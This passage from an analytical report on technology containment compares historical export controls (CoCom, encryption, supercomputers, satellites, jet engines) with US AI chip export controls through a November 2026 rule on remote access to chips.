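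Three cases are limited evidence for such a broad theory, and each has other explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources as well as many engineers, and Japan's slump after 1990 had a lot to do with a property and banking crisis. Hindsight may also have influenced which technologies were treated as decisive, and a different choice might favour a different country. If AI systems came to improve their own successors, as some advocates of control expect, being first could matter much more than it did with machine tools. Ding's historical cases cannot rule that out, because no earlier technology could carry out the research needed to improve it.

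Graylin makes an argument similar to Ding's when he praises China for trying to get good-enough AI into most of its industry instead of chasing the best model. Export controls could still matter if Ding is right. A country that wants AI in every office needs a lot of chips to run it, so on Ding's theory, a shortage of chips for running models could hurt China more than a shortage of chips for training them.

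### What electricity did for armed forces

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the same reasoning to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to help armed forces through many separate uses and greater industrial output, but only after a long delay. They also expect it to favour countries where a strong civilian industry supports it.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of naval guns, rather than the superweapon many people at the time were waiting for. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Experts misjudged even the uses that did emerge. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity probably mattered just as much in the factories. Britain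 had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

The delays were about as long as those David described. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which a single trigger fires all the guns at once. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, which was pivotal in the Second World War, used a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had discovered in 1888.

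Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test the importance of industry. The Russian military worked hard at electrification before the First World War. It trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Russian electric mines were good enough for Japan to send officers to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few electrical engineers outside such specialities. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two armies had 25 telephones. The Germans learned that army's marching orders from its communications, and they captured about 100,000 men.

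Russia was also poorer than Britain and may have been slower to adopt anything new. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, and found Russia much closer to parity. This comparison helps only a little. They concede that Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines, so the two technologies were not really separate, and one pair of countries cannot establish a general rule. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg also had causes other than bad communications.

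Michael Horowitz, who later joined Kahn in arguing against the nuclear analogy, gave a different account in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far they must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. A navy has to buy the ships and aircraft, train pilots and deck crews, and rethink how it fights, and few navies have managed this on a large scale. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits should spread quickly.

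In a 2018 article, Horowitz suggested that AI might spread quickly if military systems stay close to commercial ones, which would narrow the gap between the strongest armed forces and the rest. Ding and Dafoe dispute this, arguing that buying a dynamo does not by itself electrify an army. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Horowitz offered rapid spread as only one possible outcome. He noted that it could be prevented if the best military uses came from purely military research, or if computing cost too much for most countries. His emphasis on reorganisation also gives a reason to expect delay. The two sides differ mainly over whether the obstacle lies inside the armed forces or in the civilian industry around them.

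If AI follows electricity's timetable, Ding and Dafoe expect that its main military effects won't arrive until around the 2050s. They wrote before ChatGPT and acknowledged that adoption of new technologies may be speeding up in general.

### AI adoption so far

AI has reached individual users faster than electricity did. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) that about one person in six worldwide used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, according to David's figures. The comparison favors AI, because a household had to have wires installed to get electric light, while most people who try a chatbot already own a phone or computer with an internet connection.

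Use of AI is still uneven. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people used it in the richer countries it groups as the Global North, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. The United Arab Emirates came first, with 64%. The United States, which builds most of the strongest models, came 24th, with 28.3%. The Emirates owe their lead largely to models that other countries built, which clearly shows that a country can lead in using AI without leading in the know-how to build it.

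Microsoft based these estimates on usage data from its own products, adjusted for factors such as each country's internet access and the share of devices that run its software. They are probably least reliable where few people use those products. They also count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI, but it covers only Anthropic's Claude models, which the company does not offer in China. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, and India about a quarter as much as the average.

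So far this resembles the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found for other recent technologies, which arrived quickly nearly everywhere but were used much more in some places than in others. But neither index measures whether companies have reorganised around AI, the step that took American factories so long. China's official targets, which Graylin describes as getting AI into 70% and later 90% of industry, do not show this either, because they are plans. AI may also shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganising itself, which electric motors could not do.

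### A technology that nobody tried to withhold

The electrical equipment makers Siemens, AEG and General Electric competed for foreign customers and set up businesses in other countries. No government made a sustained attempt to keep electricity from a rival, though governments later tried to do this with computers, encryption and jet engines.

The First World War unintentionally provided the nearest thing to a test of whether electricity could be contained. Russia had depended on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when the war cut off these imports, its own industry could not make them, even with help from the Russian war industry committee. An enemy could therefore exploit a country's dependence on imported electrical products, at least for a few years and if the country's industry was weak. But the war disrupted most of Russia's trade, and nobody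 was trying to stop the country from learning to make transformers. The history of electricity is good evidence of how a general-purpose technology spreads when its makers want to sell it, but not of whether a determined government could have held it back.

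## Earlier export controls on computers, encryption and jet engines

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to stop Western goods and know-how from strengthening the armed forces of the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agreed on common lists of restricted items, and each enforced them under its own law. A government that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive sale generally needed the consent of all the others. When CoCom ended in 1994, its members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members but gives none of them a veto over another's sales.

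### What CoCom achieved

CoCom has received its strongest praise for its controls on computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study partly funded by the Commerce Department, judged these controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired a powerful Western computer and put it to use, though successful smuggling leaves little evidence. The fastest computer the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, needed ten processors to reach 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

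The Soviet bloc had more success with less advanced machines. From 1972 its factories made copies of IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes announced in 1964. Companies in allied countries also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled equipment for shaping quieter submarine propellers, and misdescribed it to get the export licences.

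It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused, because central planning would have held back the country's electronics industry anyway. Russian supercomputing collapsed when the controls loosened in the early 1990s. Goodman and colleagues found that its designers had lost their state funding and that Russian customers preferred imported workstations. Although the controls had cut Soviet designers off from Western parts, they had also protected them from Western competition.

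### Encryption

Encryption is the closest of these cases to pure knowledge. For much of the Cold War, strong ciphers came in machines built by a few governments and specialist firms. American law classed them as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Within two years, three MIT researchers had published a practical system that used the idea. Anyone with the papers and some skill could then write the software.

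The law continued to treat such software as a weapon. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that encrypts email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code, the version that programmers can read and alter, as a book. The rules exempted printed matter, so a foreign buyer could legally import the book, scan it and produce a working program. A National Academies report written while CoCom still existed had already concluded that laws could not practically stop technical data from crossing networks. It recommended lifting controls on software sold over the counter but keeping tight control of source code.

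The controls worked better on companies, which could not ignore the law as easily. An American firm that wanted easy export approval for a mass-market product had to weaken its encryption, usually by limiting keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of idle workstations. The limit did not apply to foreign companies, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The Clinton administration relaxed the controls in January 2000, letting companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

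Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, count the encryption controls as a failure and say they cost American technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales during the 1990s. That judgment is fair if the aim was to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and terrorists, who could download it. The controls probably delayed its everyday use, because most people accept whatever their browser gives them, and the delay presumably helped American intelligence for some years. In 2015 researchers showed that the controls had also left a security risk, because an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys that the old rules had required.

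### Fast computers and the test of controllability

Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this rule unworkable because factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first models. The controls narrowed to the fastest machines, which only American and Japanese firms made at the time. The two governments had agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales of these machines.

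Goodman and colleagues set out three premises that must hold for such a policy to make sense:

- Some important military problems need powerful computers, and nobody can solve them properly without.
- Some hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

The last premise, controllability, is a matter of degree. Supercomputers of the early 1980s were large and expensive, and their makers built few of them and installed each one themselves. Workstations in the 1990s sold by the thousand through dealers who might not know the final customer. Owners could make some models faster by plugging in extra processors, without telling anyone. Makers also replaced their models every couple of years, and nobody tracked the old machines when they changed hands.

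The Stanford researchers then turned the premises into a range of speeds, measured in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations a second. The bottom of the range is the speed of the best computer that hostile countries can build or that nobody can realistically keep from them. The top is the speed needed for the least demanding military use still out of their reach. A legal limit between the two keeps something useful from an adversary. In mid-1995 the bottom stood at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and a group of military research uses needed about 7,000 or more. The researchers expected the bottom to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, so even a well-chosen limit would keep those uses from adversaries for only about two years.

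Better software weakened the controls because a given military calculation came to need less computing power, while the power of freely available machines kept rising. New, harder calculations could still justify controls, but Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses would soon run on machines that nobody could control.

The government had already raised its threshold for a supercomputer from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China and Russia could have machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. In August 2000 it raised both limits to 28,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, which was close to or above the 1996 limit for sales of supercomputers to civilian buyers without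 a licence.

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), from the audit office of the US Congress, questioned whether the government had to loosen controls in 1996. It criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. For example, the study had not worked out what tighter control would cost, and its figures for how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also concluded that China, India and Russia had no ready source of faster computers outside the controls. American companies dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and the three countries could themselves build only small numbers of machines, of about 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops by most estimates.

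GAO and the Stanford team disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. GAO asked whether anyone else would sell China a fast computer, while the Stanford team asked whether the United States could keep track of the thousands its own companies sold. The early results of the 1996 rules gave GAO some support. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, as most sales no longer needed one, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American officials could sometimes visit a computer after its sale, but they could verify only its location, not what it was calculating.

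Clustering then undermined GAO's case for control. If a calculation can be split into parts, many cheap networked computers can do the work of one fast one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the newest limit, from readily available parts. Scientists at Los Alamos told the auditors that such clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did. A buyer without the skill to run a cluster therefore still gained from owning a supercomputer. But that skill was spreading, and the Los Alamos scientists regularly talked with people in other countries who were solving the same problems.

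India shows how restrictions could encourage a country to build its own supercomputers. In 1986 it received an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept its other scientists away from the machine. Indian researchers disliked the conditions and the price of foreign supercomputers, and by 1992 they had built their own, the Param 8600, by linking 64 nodes of commercial processors. India had no suitable chip factories, but it could import the processors because the controls were aimed at whole computers.

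In 1998 a follow-up by the Stanford team, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, called hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a use for the computers that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that a shortage of computing power would badly delay. GAO reported that the Department of Energy thought faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on testing. A country building a first, simple bomb needed no more than a personal computer, so the controls had been useful mainly against advanced rivals.

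### Commercial satellites

American companies led the world in communications satellites, and in the 1990s some of their customers launched these satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After a Chinese rocket crashed in 1996, engineers from two American firms helped investigate, and Congress feared their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. It responded with a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the munitions list from March 1999. Even buyers in allied countries then had to wait for a State Department licence, sometimes for a single component.

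The law can hardly have contributed to the fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, as Leung and colleagues say it did, because it was in force for less than a year of that period. From 1996 until it took effect, commercial satellites were under the looser Commerce Department rules. Better evidence of harm came later, when the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. From 2005 China launched several of these satellites for paying customers. The manufacturer dropped the line in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly classified some components, so the satellites had not been free of American technology. By then Congress had given the president power to loosen the rules for everyone except China and a few other countries, and he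 did so in 2014.

The law kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, and China lost a good deal of launch business as a result. But it could not undo any advice that Chinese engineers had already received, and their rockets went on to fly successfully for more than a decade. The Europeans could sell satellites outside the American rules because they had their own satellite industry and had not agreed to the same restrictions.

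### Jet engines and combat aircraft

Jet engines are at the other extreme from encryption. The hottest turbine blades work in gas above their metal's melting point, so each blade needs fine internal passages for cooling air, a protective coating and, in advanced engines, a structure grown as a single crystal. A competitor who takes the engine apart can measure the blade but cannot learn from the measurements how to cast thousands of them without flaws. Western governments allow complete civil aircraft engines to be sold quite freely and guard the methods for making these parts much more closely. China's C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, flies on engines from an American-French company.

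Jet engines were easier to copy when they were simpler. Britain sold the Soviet Union a few dozen Rolls-Royce jet engines in 1946 and 1947, and within about two years Soviet factories were producing a copy that powered the MiG-15 fighter. In 1975 Britain licensed China to make the Rolls-Royce Spey. Chinese engineers built and tested a few by 1980, but regular production began only in the early 2000s. The delay was partly due to a lack of aircraft to put the engine in, so it overstates the technical difficulty. Even so, drawings and foreign teachers were not enough for China to start regular production quickly.

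Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so much more complex that a rising country can no longer save much time or money by copying the leader. Many scholars of international relations assume that it can, an idea known as the "advantage of backwardness". The paper compares Germany's effort to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which made earlier battleships obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and its nearest Chinese equivalent, the J-20, entered service 12 years later, in 2017.

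In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, published in War on the Rocks, explains why stolen data may not be enough to copy an aircraft. A tiny imperfection can make a modern aircraft fail or show up on an enemy's radar, so makers need years of testing to find and remove such faults. A thief who obtains the final design still has to learn how to build it that precisely.

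The comparison between battleships and fighters is weaker because the imitators started from different positions. Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, with steelmakers as good as Britain's, while China in the 1990s was poor and far behind in aviation. China's slower imitation could therefore reflect its starting point as much as the complexity of the aircraft. The history of jet engines supports the Gillis' emphasis on complexity, because the Soviet Union was also behind the West when it quickly copied British engines.

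In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the argument. Horowitz's earlier work linked how fast a military technology spreads partly to how much it shares with commercial ones, which is a reason not to extend the Gillis' conclusion to AI. Stealth coatings have few civilian customers, but AI companies serve a huge commercial market, and in doing so they train engineers and spread tools. A rival also may not need an exact copy. China has invested heavily in missiles that could destroy American fighters on the ground, and it did not need to match the F-22 to build them.

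The gap has narrowed since the Gillis wrote. The first J-20s used Russian engines, but later ones have Chinese engines, and China now has several hundred of the aircraft. Containment worked here in the sense of a delay of a decade or more. Export controls may explain only part of that delay, since the experience with the Spey suggests that China would have struggled even with Western help.

### Which features went with success

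Controls lasted longest where few companies could make the product, others could not learn to make it from a description or a sample, the suppliers' governments agreed, and substitutes were slow to appear. Jet engines met all four conditions for decades, while encryption software met none once the methods were public. Satellites were complex, but European companies could make them and their governments had not joined the controls.

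Four cases are too few to establish a rule, because the four features can combine in sixteen ways and no case here illustrates most of them. The features are also hard to separate, since a product that is hard to make usually has few makers. Anyone choosing the cases already knows how they ended, which can bias the choice. Success also means different things across the cases, from keeping a machine out of the Soviet Union to protecting missile know-how. The most persuasive evidence comes from computers, where much the same rules, aimed at much the same countries, worked around 1980 but not by 2000, after fast processors had become a mass-market product and people had learned to link them together. This makes it likely that the features themselves matter, and not just something peculiar to each technology.

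American officials who want to control an emerging technology must now make a similar assessment. Cremean explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how the control would affect American research and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Applying these criteria, Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and that many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

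The table gives rough judgements of how AI's ingredients rate on the four features. It lists chipmaking machines separately from chips.

| | Few suppliers | Hard to copy | Suppliers' governments agree | Slow to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Finished weights | At the frontier | No, once leaked | Largely untried | Partly |
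| Skilled people | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Specialised data | Varies | No, once leaked | Largely untried | Varies |
| Published algorithms | No | No | No | No |

Chipmaking machines are the closest parallel to jet engines. CSET reported in 2020 that American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94% of the market, and that ASML produced only a few dozen of its best lithography machines a year, at $116 million each. Leung and colleagues, who are sceptical of most controls on AI, also made an exception for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips. CSET warned that restricting chips without first restricting the machines would help China's own chip industry. For example, after American rules stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers, China used its own in the Sunway TaihuLight, which became the fastest computer in the world in 2016. CSET's example is weaker than it looks,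 because those processors belonged to a series that began years before the ban, although the ban did give their makers more business.

Finished weights are harder to classify. A company that keeps its weights secret can cut off customers at once, as Anthropic did under the American order of June 2026. Those customers can then switch to an open-weight model, with some loss of capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British and American government test in which one such model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

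Governments can restrict AI chips, the building blocks of AI supercomputers, whereas the supercomputers of the 1990s could be built from ordinary processors that anyone could buy. But AI companies routinely link thousands of chips, so they already have the skill that made speed limits on single machines obsolete. A buyer who can get only slower chips can use more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Limiting the speed of each chip therefore does little unless it makes the extra expense and electricity use prohibitive, or something else restricts how many slower chips a country can buy.

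## Chip export controls since 2022 as a test of control over compute

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to restrict China's supply of the chips used for AI. It began by limiting how powerful each exported chip could be, and four years later it also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. This is the most direct test so far of whether a government can hold back a rival's AI by restricting compute. It resembles a natural experiment but lacks a comparison group. Apart from the United States, no country has both an AI industry like China's and free access to American chips, so nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

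Comparing China before and after 2022 does not solve this problem. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rules and set off a worldwide boom. Chinese companies still had chips they had bought earlier, the US government changed the rules almost every year, and the Chinese government responded with subsidies. The evidence therefore cannot give a single figure for the effect of the controls, but it can help show whether Chinese developers have fewer chips because of them and whether the shortage has held back their AI. The evidence on the first question is much better.

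### How the rules changed

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and new limits on chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Stricter test for chips, more chipmaking tools, and licences for 43 countries, to stop resale to China |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need, and 140 more organisations on a trade blacklist |
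| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on computing power for most of the world |
| April to July 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then a reversal |
| December 2025 | Approval of sales of the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, licences for five more countries, and formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Several of these changes closed gaps that companies had found in earlier versions. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, officials replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had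 far less processing power but exchanged data with its memory very quickly, which made it good at running finished models. In December 2024, officials extended the controls to memory. Earlier controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

The AI Diffusion Rule went furthest. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. Close allies had almost unlimited access to American chips, while China and other countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked.

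### How many chips China can make

The best evidence that the controls are having an effect is how few AI chips China produces. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis, compares Nvidia's published plans with those of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Its median case for Huawei's output uses the highest public estimates, and its high case doubles them.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
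|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

McGuire's figure of 4% for 2026 is therefore generous. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and falls to 1% in 2027. The share falls even though Huawei makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. In late 2025 the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and McGuire expects the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Some of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than the one it was already selling.

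*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a lower estimate. It projects that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which together will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce. The two estimates are closer than they look, because this one counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of several American companies.

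The number of chips Huawei made in 2025 is uncertain. The American government estimated 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. Some of the silicon also came from outside China. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's sales may therefore overstate what Chinese factories can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out the checks that chip factories and packaging companies should make on orders for advanced chips.

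McGuire helped design the controls and has an interest in their success, but his conclusion does not depend on precise numbers. Even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold between late 2025 and 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power per year as Nvidia.

The controls on chipmaking tools probably explain more of this gap than the controls on chips do. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot get beyond a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for the A100 because it cannot buy the machines for a more advanced one. The tool restrictions began during the first Trump administration, before the 2022 chip rules. Some opponents of the chip controls accept that the tool controls work. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that broad chip bans speed up China's rise but supports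 keeping the limits that Japan and the Netherlands agreed to place on chipmaking machines.

### Whether Chinese developers are short of chips

Chinese developers can also use chips they bought before the controls, imports that the rules still allow, smuggled chips and rented ones. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, takes all of these into account in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* (July 2026). He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China, and expects that ratio to last for another five years. That gap is much smaller than a comparison of Huawei's output with Nvidia's would suggest.

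The developers themselves say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that bans on shipping advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025, a technical paper on DeepSeek's V3.2 model said the model knew less about the world than leading American ones because it had been trained with less computing power. The paper's statement is useful evidence because it identifies a specific weakness and its cause. General complaints of shortage are weaker evidence because American companies make them too. McGuire said in his debate with Mallaby that every American AI company was extremely short of computing power.

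McGuire also points out that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025. He thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies cannot get the chips, but weak sales could be part of the reason. Schneider says it has been very hard to sell software in China, and puts the annual revenue of Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax at roughly $150 million. A company that earns so little might not build huge data centres even if it could buy the chips.

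A chip shortage can also hurt a country without making its best model much worse. Schneider points out that training a model takes far less computing than serving it to large numbers of users. A Chinese company can train a strong model by concentrating its chips on one run, then lack enough chips to serve many customers. This would explain why China has good models but few data centres abroad. McGuire knows of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owns and operates. Schneider expects China to export its models for other people to run on their own chips, because it will need the chips it makes for use at home.

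### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites 2024 reporting in which dealers in a Shenzhen market described selling hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because researchers had to work from court cases, press reports and online advertisements.

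If the middle estimate is about right, smuggling matters a lot to China but barely affects the balance between the two countries. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company doubled its output in 2025, which implies that it made a little over two million AI chips in 2024. The 140,000 smuggled chips would be about 6% of that total. But McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as an Nvidia H100. On that basis, 140,000 smuggled chips of H100 quality would provide more computing power than the 200,000 chips that the American government expected China to make in 2025.

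Better enforcement could therefore have a noticeable effect. Chatham House describes a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. This would address a present weakness, that an exporter may lose track of a chip after its first sale. But it would not stop Chinese customers from using chips in authorised places over the internet.

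### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The bureau had published advice that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. This made it hard to tell illegal diversion from legal business. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a company with Chinese connections that has bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe this. Chinese companies could have gained much the same benefit without any smuggling by renting Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia.

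To close this gap, the bureau released an interim rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

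That is tiny compared with the data centre that McGuire described as the largest in operation in late 2025, which had the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or about five months on 750 similar chips. The rule would therefore still allow a Chinese company to train a model as good as one from late 2024, but not one near today's frontier. The threshold applies to any group of data centres that share work, so a company could not easily avoid it by splitting a training run between several sites.

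Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that if a data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is needed. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau will consider applications case by case. An exception covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exception depends on honest reporting of how they are used.

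The rule also requires licences for almost all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. Brookings' *Ball game's over* had warned that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market. Malaysia is cooperating at least partly, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

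The rule may not survive a challenge in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had lobbied for a law giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress had not passed that law when the rule came out. The rule also seems not to cover servers in the United States. It applies to chips sent to data centres abroad, whereas McGuire's example of legal renting was DeepSeek training a model on the American servers of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The rule is too new to have shown any effect on Chinese developers.

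### Models trained on Chinese chips

If Chinese companies can train strong models on Chinese chips, closing these gaps will matter less. Graylin said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that a Chinese food delivery company had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. He thought the model was only a few months behind the American leaders and that this changed what Americans had believed about their advantage in chips. Schneider names Meituan as the food delivery company that builds leading models.

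Graylin gave no source for the number of chips. He also compared the model's size with that of Claude Opus, but Anthropic has not published that figure. His claim is still plausible, because Huawei engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the company's AI chips. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model.

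If Graylin's figure is right, 50,000 Huawei chips, at 60% of an H100 each, would equal about 30,000 H100s, or roughly a ninth of the largest data centre of late 2025. They would take up an eighth of Huawei's 2025 output in McGuire's median case, so a few Chinese companies could build clusters like this, but dozens could not. The example is good evidence that the controls cannot stop China from training large models, and it is compatible with McGuire's claim that China cannot make enough chips to keep up.

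### Whether the controls push China to make its own chips

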